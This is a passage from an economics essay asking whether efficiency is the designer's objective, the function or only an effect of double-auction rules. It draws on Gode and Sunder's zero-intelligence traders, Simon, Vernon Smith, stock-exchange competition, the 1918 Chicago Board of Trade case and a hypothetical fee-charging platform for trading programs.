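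Stock exchanges do most of their trading continuously, even though matching quotes in batches tends to be more efficient, at least among random traders. This counts against the idea that selection has favoured allocative efficiency above all. People may adapt well enough to make the difference small, but speed, or somebody's interest in it, has evidently mattered as well.

People who think institutions have purposes can also point out that the tests covered only a single trading session. Over several years, traders may abandon a market that wastes their gains, and its operators may then improve the rules. A market that includes these people does respond to some disturbances. But the operators respond to losing customers, and traders will notice high fees or slow trades much more readily than surplus that nobody received. The buyer who values a unit at 6 and loses it to the buyer who values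 it at 4 cannot see that the wrong person got it, because values are private.

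## Is efficiency the designer's objective?

The people who write an auction's rules can aim at efficiency even if none of its traders do. The auction would then serve their aim without having any of its own, as a clock helps its owner to be on time.

### What makes something an artifact

Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, uses clocks to explain how an artifact relates to its purpose. Whether a clock tells the time depends on what Simon calls its inner environment (its parts and how they fit together) and its outer environment (its surroundings). A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless during the Arctic winter. A clock that can't keep time on a rolling ship may still keep good time on a mantelpiece.

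In Gode and Sunder's market, the auction rules are the inner environment, and the traders, with their values and costs, are the outer one. Replacing students with ZI-C programs changed the outer environment a great deal but hardly affected efficiency. Efficiency fell much more with ZI-U programs, which could trade at a loss.

A clock's purpose belongs to the people who make or use it. Similarly, if an economist picks auction rules because they raise the surplus, efficiency is the economist's objective, even though the auction itself fails the tests of agency.

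But people can make an artifact without planning it. Simon writes that they make artificial things "not always or usually with full forethought". He once told a class of architecture students that medieval cities, for all their marvellous patterns, had mostly grown out of countless individual decisions. The students were astonished because they assumed that a pattern needs a planner. An auction could likewise be an efficient artifact even if nobody meant it to be efficient.

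### Who chose the measure

The best argument that efficiency is the designer's objective is that somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. In the 1993 experiment, Gode and Sunder chose to judge the market by its allocative efficiency, which none of the traders could have calculated.

The operator of a real exchange sees only quotes, which can be very misleading. Smith describes the uniform-price double auction, a design that experimenters invented. Throughout each trading period, the software shows traders the price at which the market would currently clear and which of their quotes it would accept. Traders can revise their quotes until the period ends, and then all trades take place at one price. Most traders end up quoting close to the displayed price.

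Suppose the buyers with values of 10, 8 and 6 in the five-unit market all bid 5.60, and the sellers with costs of 1, 3 and 5 all ask 5.40. The surplus revealed by these quotes is 3 × 0.20, or 0.60, but the true surplus is 15. Smith reports that these auctions routinely reached efficiencies of 95% to 100%, sometimes when the quotes revealed as little as 5% to 10% of the available surplus. The experimenters could measure efficiency only because they had assigned the values.

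Even someone who knows all the values must still choose a standard. The table scores three possible outcomes of the five-unit market, none of which requires anyone to trade at a loss. The last is the 33% outcome from the first section, with every trade at the midpoint between value and cost:

| | Three trades, all at 5.50 | Three trades, at 2, 7 and 5.50 | Five trades, at 9.50, 7.50, 5.50, 3.50 and 1.50 |
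|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative efficiency | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gap between highest and lowest price | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Traders who gain, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Gap between highest and lowest profit | 4.50 | 8 | 0 |
| Exchange's income from a fee of 0.20 per trade | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The last outcome is by far the least efficient and has the most erratic prices, but it is the only one in which everyone gains, and they all gain the same amount. An exchange that charges a fee per trade would also prefer it.

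A surplus of 15 would be enough to give all ten traders 1.50 each, three times what they earn in the last column. That is an argument for efficiency, but somebody would have to collect the money and share it out, which the auction doesn't do.

LiCalzi and colleagues explicitly took the designer's point of view in their study of resampling. They put efficiency first and added three secondary criteria: traders' protection, the average gap between the best bid and the best ask, and the rate at which the market cancels quotes. Considering any of the three favoured the price band over random clearing, but the simulations could not show how much weight each should get.

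A double auction can succeed even where allocative efficiency has no meaning. The Iowa Electronic Market, which Smith describes, is meant to forecast elections by letting people trade shares in the candidates. In its first market, on the 1988 US presidential election, each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's share of the vote. One share in every candidate, including a share in "the rest of the field", paid $2.50 whatever the result, so trading could not increase the traders' total payout. Across many elections, the market's closing prices had an average error of 1.5%, compared with 1.9% for exit polls.

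Simon judges the zero-intelligence experiment by another standard: whether markets clear, or balance supply and demand. He cites it as evidence that they can do so with very simple traders. He denies that markets produce an optimal allocation and finds it remarkable enough that they often clear. A market can clear without allocating goods optimally. In the last column of the table, every seller sells and every buyer buys, but two thirds of the possible surplus is lost. Simon gives Gode and Sunder too little credit, since they measured the surplus directly.

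All this supports the view that the standard of success comes from outside the auction, but the person who chose the standard may not have been trying to meet it. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature isn't trying to raise it. Gode and Sunder wanted to know how efficient the market was, not to make it efficient. When they first saw high efficiency, they took it for a software bug.

### Auctions that nobody invented

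Traders shouted bids and offers in Chicago's grain pits in the nineteenth century, long before anyone measured the efficiency of a double auction, so nobody at the time could have checked whether these markets were efficient.

Smith distinguishes two ways an institution can come to work well. Constructivist rationality is the deliberate use of reason to create rules that should produce better outcomes. Ecological rationality is the order that emerges from cultural and biological evolution, in customs and rules that people follow without being able to explain them. Smith warns against assuming that if an institution works, somebody in the forgotten past must have created it for that purpose.

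Smith's example of construction going wrong is California's electricity market. The state deregulated wholesale prices but kept retail prices fixed at a level meant to cover average costs. Wholesale prices then soared when demand peaked, but customers had no reason to use less. Smith puts the distributors' avoidable losses at about $15 billion. The planners had thought of price as a way to raise revenue and neglected its effect on how much electricity people use.

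Most designed markets involve some of each kind of rationality. In the laboratory, Smith and two colleagues tested an alternative to the Californian rules that let customers go without 16% of peak demand in return for a discount. When four people bought the power and could hold out for lower prices, prices came close to the competitive level and hardly fluctuated. When software did the buying and revealed all the demand, prices were much higher and very volatile. Smith thinks reasoning is a good way to produce new designs but a poor way to pick the ones that will last. He regards repeated testing and revision as a sort of evolution, which continues once a design is in use and meets conditions that nobody thought to test.

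### Did double auctions survive because they were efficient?

Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped their users survive, which is a claim about ecological rationality. He gives no historical evidence for it, but his own experiments make it more plausible. If random traders can capture nearly all the surplus, a town with a double auction might have grown richer than its neighbours even if nobody there understood why the market worked.

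Smith says that cultures with markets have become wealthier than cultures without them. That comparison doesn't explain why people would have kept double auctions instead of some other kind of market.

Simon explains that such an argument needs a mechanism. Camouflage explains why Arctic animals are white only if natural selection, or some other process, makes useful traits more common. For double auctions, we would want to find different market designs competing for the same traders, and trade moving towards the more efficient ones. The most informative cases would be those in which the more efficient design was slower or earned its owners less. If it still attracted more trade, efficiency would be the likely reason. If efficient designs succeeded only when they were also fast and profitable, we couldn't tell which advantage had mattered.

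The evidence in these sources on whether selection favours efficient markets is thin, and most of it suggests that it doesn't. Laboratory double auctions are more efficient and reach equilibrium faster than markets in which sellers post fixed prices, but shops still post prices. Smith explains that a shop would otherwise have to train every clerk to negotiate, and that mass retailing, which began in the 1880s, saved more on distribution than it lost through the less efficient exchange at posted prices. So selection may have favoured whichever way of getting goods to customers was cheapest overall. This could be called efficiency, but in a broader sense than Gode and Sunder measured. If "efficiency" includes every advantage that a surviving market has, the claim that efficient markets survive is true by definition.

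Stock exchanges are a closer test, because they compete for the same trades. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, count 13 US stock exchanges, which together traded about $50 trillion of shares a year. All 13 used continuous trading, despite the costly race for speed that it encourages. Another version of the study, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, models why none of them switched to another design. Competition keeps trading fees down, but exchanges also make money by selling speed. An exchange that adopted a design in which speed mattered less would reduce that income, so an inefficient design can persist despite competition.

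The inefficiency in that model is the cost of the race for speed, so the model doesn't show that continuous auctions allocate shares badly. But it describes selection that favours exchange owners over the market as a whole, and such selection is the main rival to Sunder's explanation.

Even real selection for efficiency need not lead to the best design. Simon compares evolution to a walker who only goes uphill and so may end up on a small hill across the valley from a mountain. He thinks a society starting afresh would choose metric units, but one that already uses English units may never find it worthwhile to switch. Traders are in a similar position if a better exchange opens, because the first to move would have nobody to trade with.

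Smith is more optimistic. He writes that evolved systems are rational, or are becoming so, in the sense that they serve the needs of the people whose interactions created them. On this view, whom a market serves depends largely on who created it. If brokers created an exchange, its rules may serve brokers better than they serve other traders.

Better historical evidence could settle some of this. *Steps toward an Ecology of Markets* calls for a "natural history of markets", which would classify the forms markets take and study how they change. Until such work is done, Sunder's suggestion remains a reasonable guess.

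### Purpose, function and effect

The question is difficult partly because "What is this rule for?" can mean several things. A rule's purpose is what the people who adopted it wanted it to achieve. Its function, as used here, is whatever it does that explains why it has lasted. Its effects are anything it brings about, whether or not anyone wanted them or kept the rule because of them. Efficiency could be a rule's purpose or its function, or it could be only an effect.

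People can also be responsible for an effect they didn't intend, if they could have foreseen it and had the power to change the rule. Who is responsible for a market's efficiency is therefore a separate question from who intended it.

#### The laboratory market

Sunder first wrote the trading software in 1984, for research and teaching. The rule that cancels all quotes after each trade was meant to simplify the auction, but LiCalzi and colleagues found that random traders' efficiency depends heavily on it.

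Efficiency may do more to explain why economists have kept using double auctions in the laboratory. Experimenters can see the efficiency figures, and a market that reliably gives a clear result is useful for teaching and for comparison with earlier work. Selection for efficiency may therefore be most plausible in the laboratory, although convenience and habit would also explain the auctions' continued use there.

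Gode and Sunder are responsible for the rules, the supply and demand schedules, and their conclusions. Nobody is worse off when two ZI-C programs miss a profitable trade, but if the traders are students paid according to their profits, the experimenters are also responsible for any earnings the students lose because of a bad rule.

#### An old commodity exchange

An exchange that has grown up over decades has no single designer, but the economist William Jackson argues that somebody must organise a market before anyone can trade in it. He adds that this work is easy to overlook because many people share it.

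People may disagree about what a market rule is for. In 1906 the Chicago Board of Trade ruled that, between the end of one day's trading and the start of the next, its members could buy grain still on its way to the city only at the closing bid. The US government called this price-fixing. The exchange replied that it wanted to limit its members' working hours and break the hold of a few warehouse owners over this part of the trade. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court upheld the rule. It considered the purpose relevant, but added that good intentions would not save an otherwise objectionable rule. It relied on the rule's narrow scope and its effects, which included moving more of the trade into the exchange's public sessions.

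Public trading may well have improved the allocation of grain, because more buyers and sellers could see one another's quotes. But the exchange did not list allocative efficiency among the rule's purposes, and nobody could have measured it. The rule's function is harder to identify than its stated purposes, though the rule presumably lasted because it suited enough of the members, who could have voted to change it.

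The members are jointly responsible for such a rule, including those who joined after its adoption and kept it. Alvin Roth, an economist who designs markets, says in Thought Economics that markets are like languages in that people make them without feeling that they control them. But he adds that an individual marketplace, unlike a language, has proprietors who can change its rules when something goes wrong. Because proprietors have that power, they are responsible for the rules even if they did not design them.

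#### A platform for software agents

A company might charge a fee for each trade in a double auction it runs for programs that trade on their owners' behalf. Its purpose in choosing the rules would be revenue. The rules would last if they kept bringing in money, so their function would also be revenue, and efficiency would be at most a means to it.

Efficiency will sometimes be a good means to profit for the company that runs the platform. In the five-unit market, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 each earn 4.50 if every trade takes place at 5.50, but only 0.50 if the platform arranges five trades to collect more fees. That would give them a strong reason to move to a rival. If there is no rival, or if all the other traders are on this platform, the company can ignore them.

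A different fee would change which outcome the company prefers. If it took 10% of the surplus, it would earn 1.50 from the efficient outcome and 0.50 from the one with five trades. But it would need to know the traders' values and costs to calculate the fee, and owners could pay less by misreporting them.

If the platform requires owners to register price limits for their programs, it has information that the grain exchange didn't have. It can use the limits to estimate how much surplus its auction loses, or to arrange as many trades as possible. The owners are responsible for setting sensible limits and for their programs' instructions, while the company is responsible for the matching rules and the fee. Once the company has the limits, it can't excuse a wasteful auction by saying that values are private.
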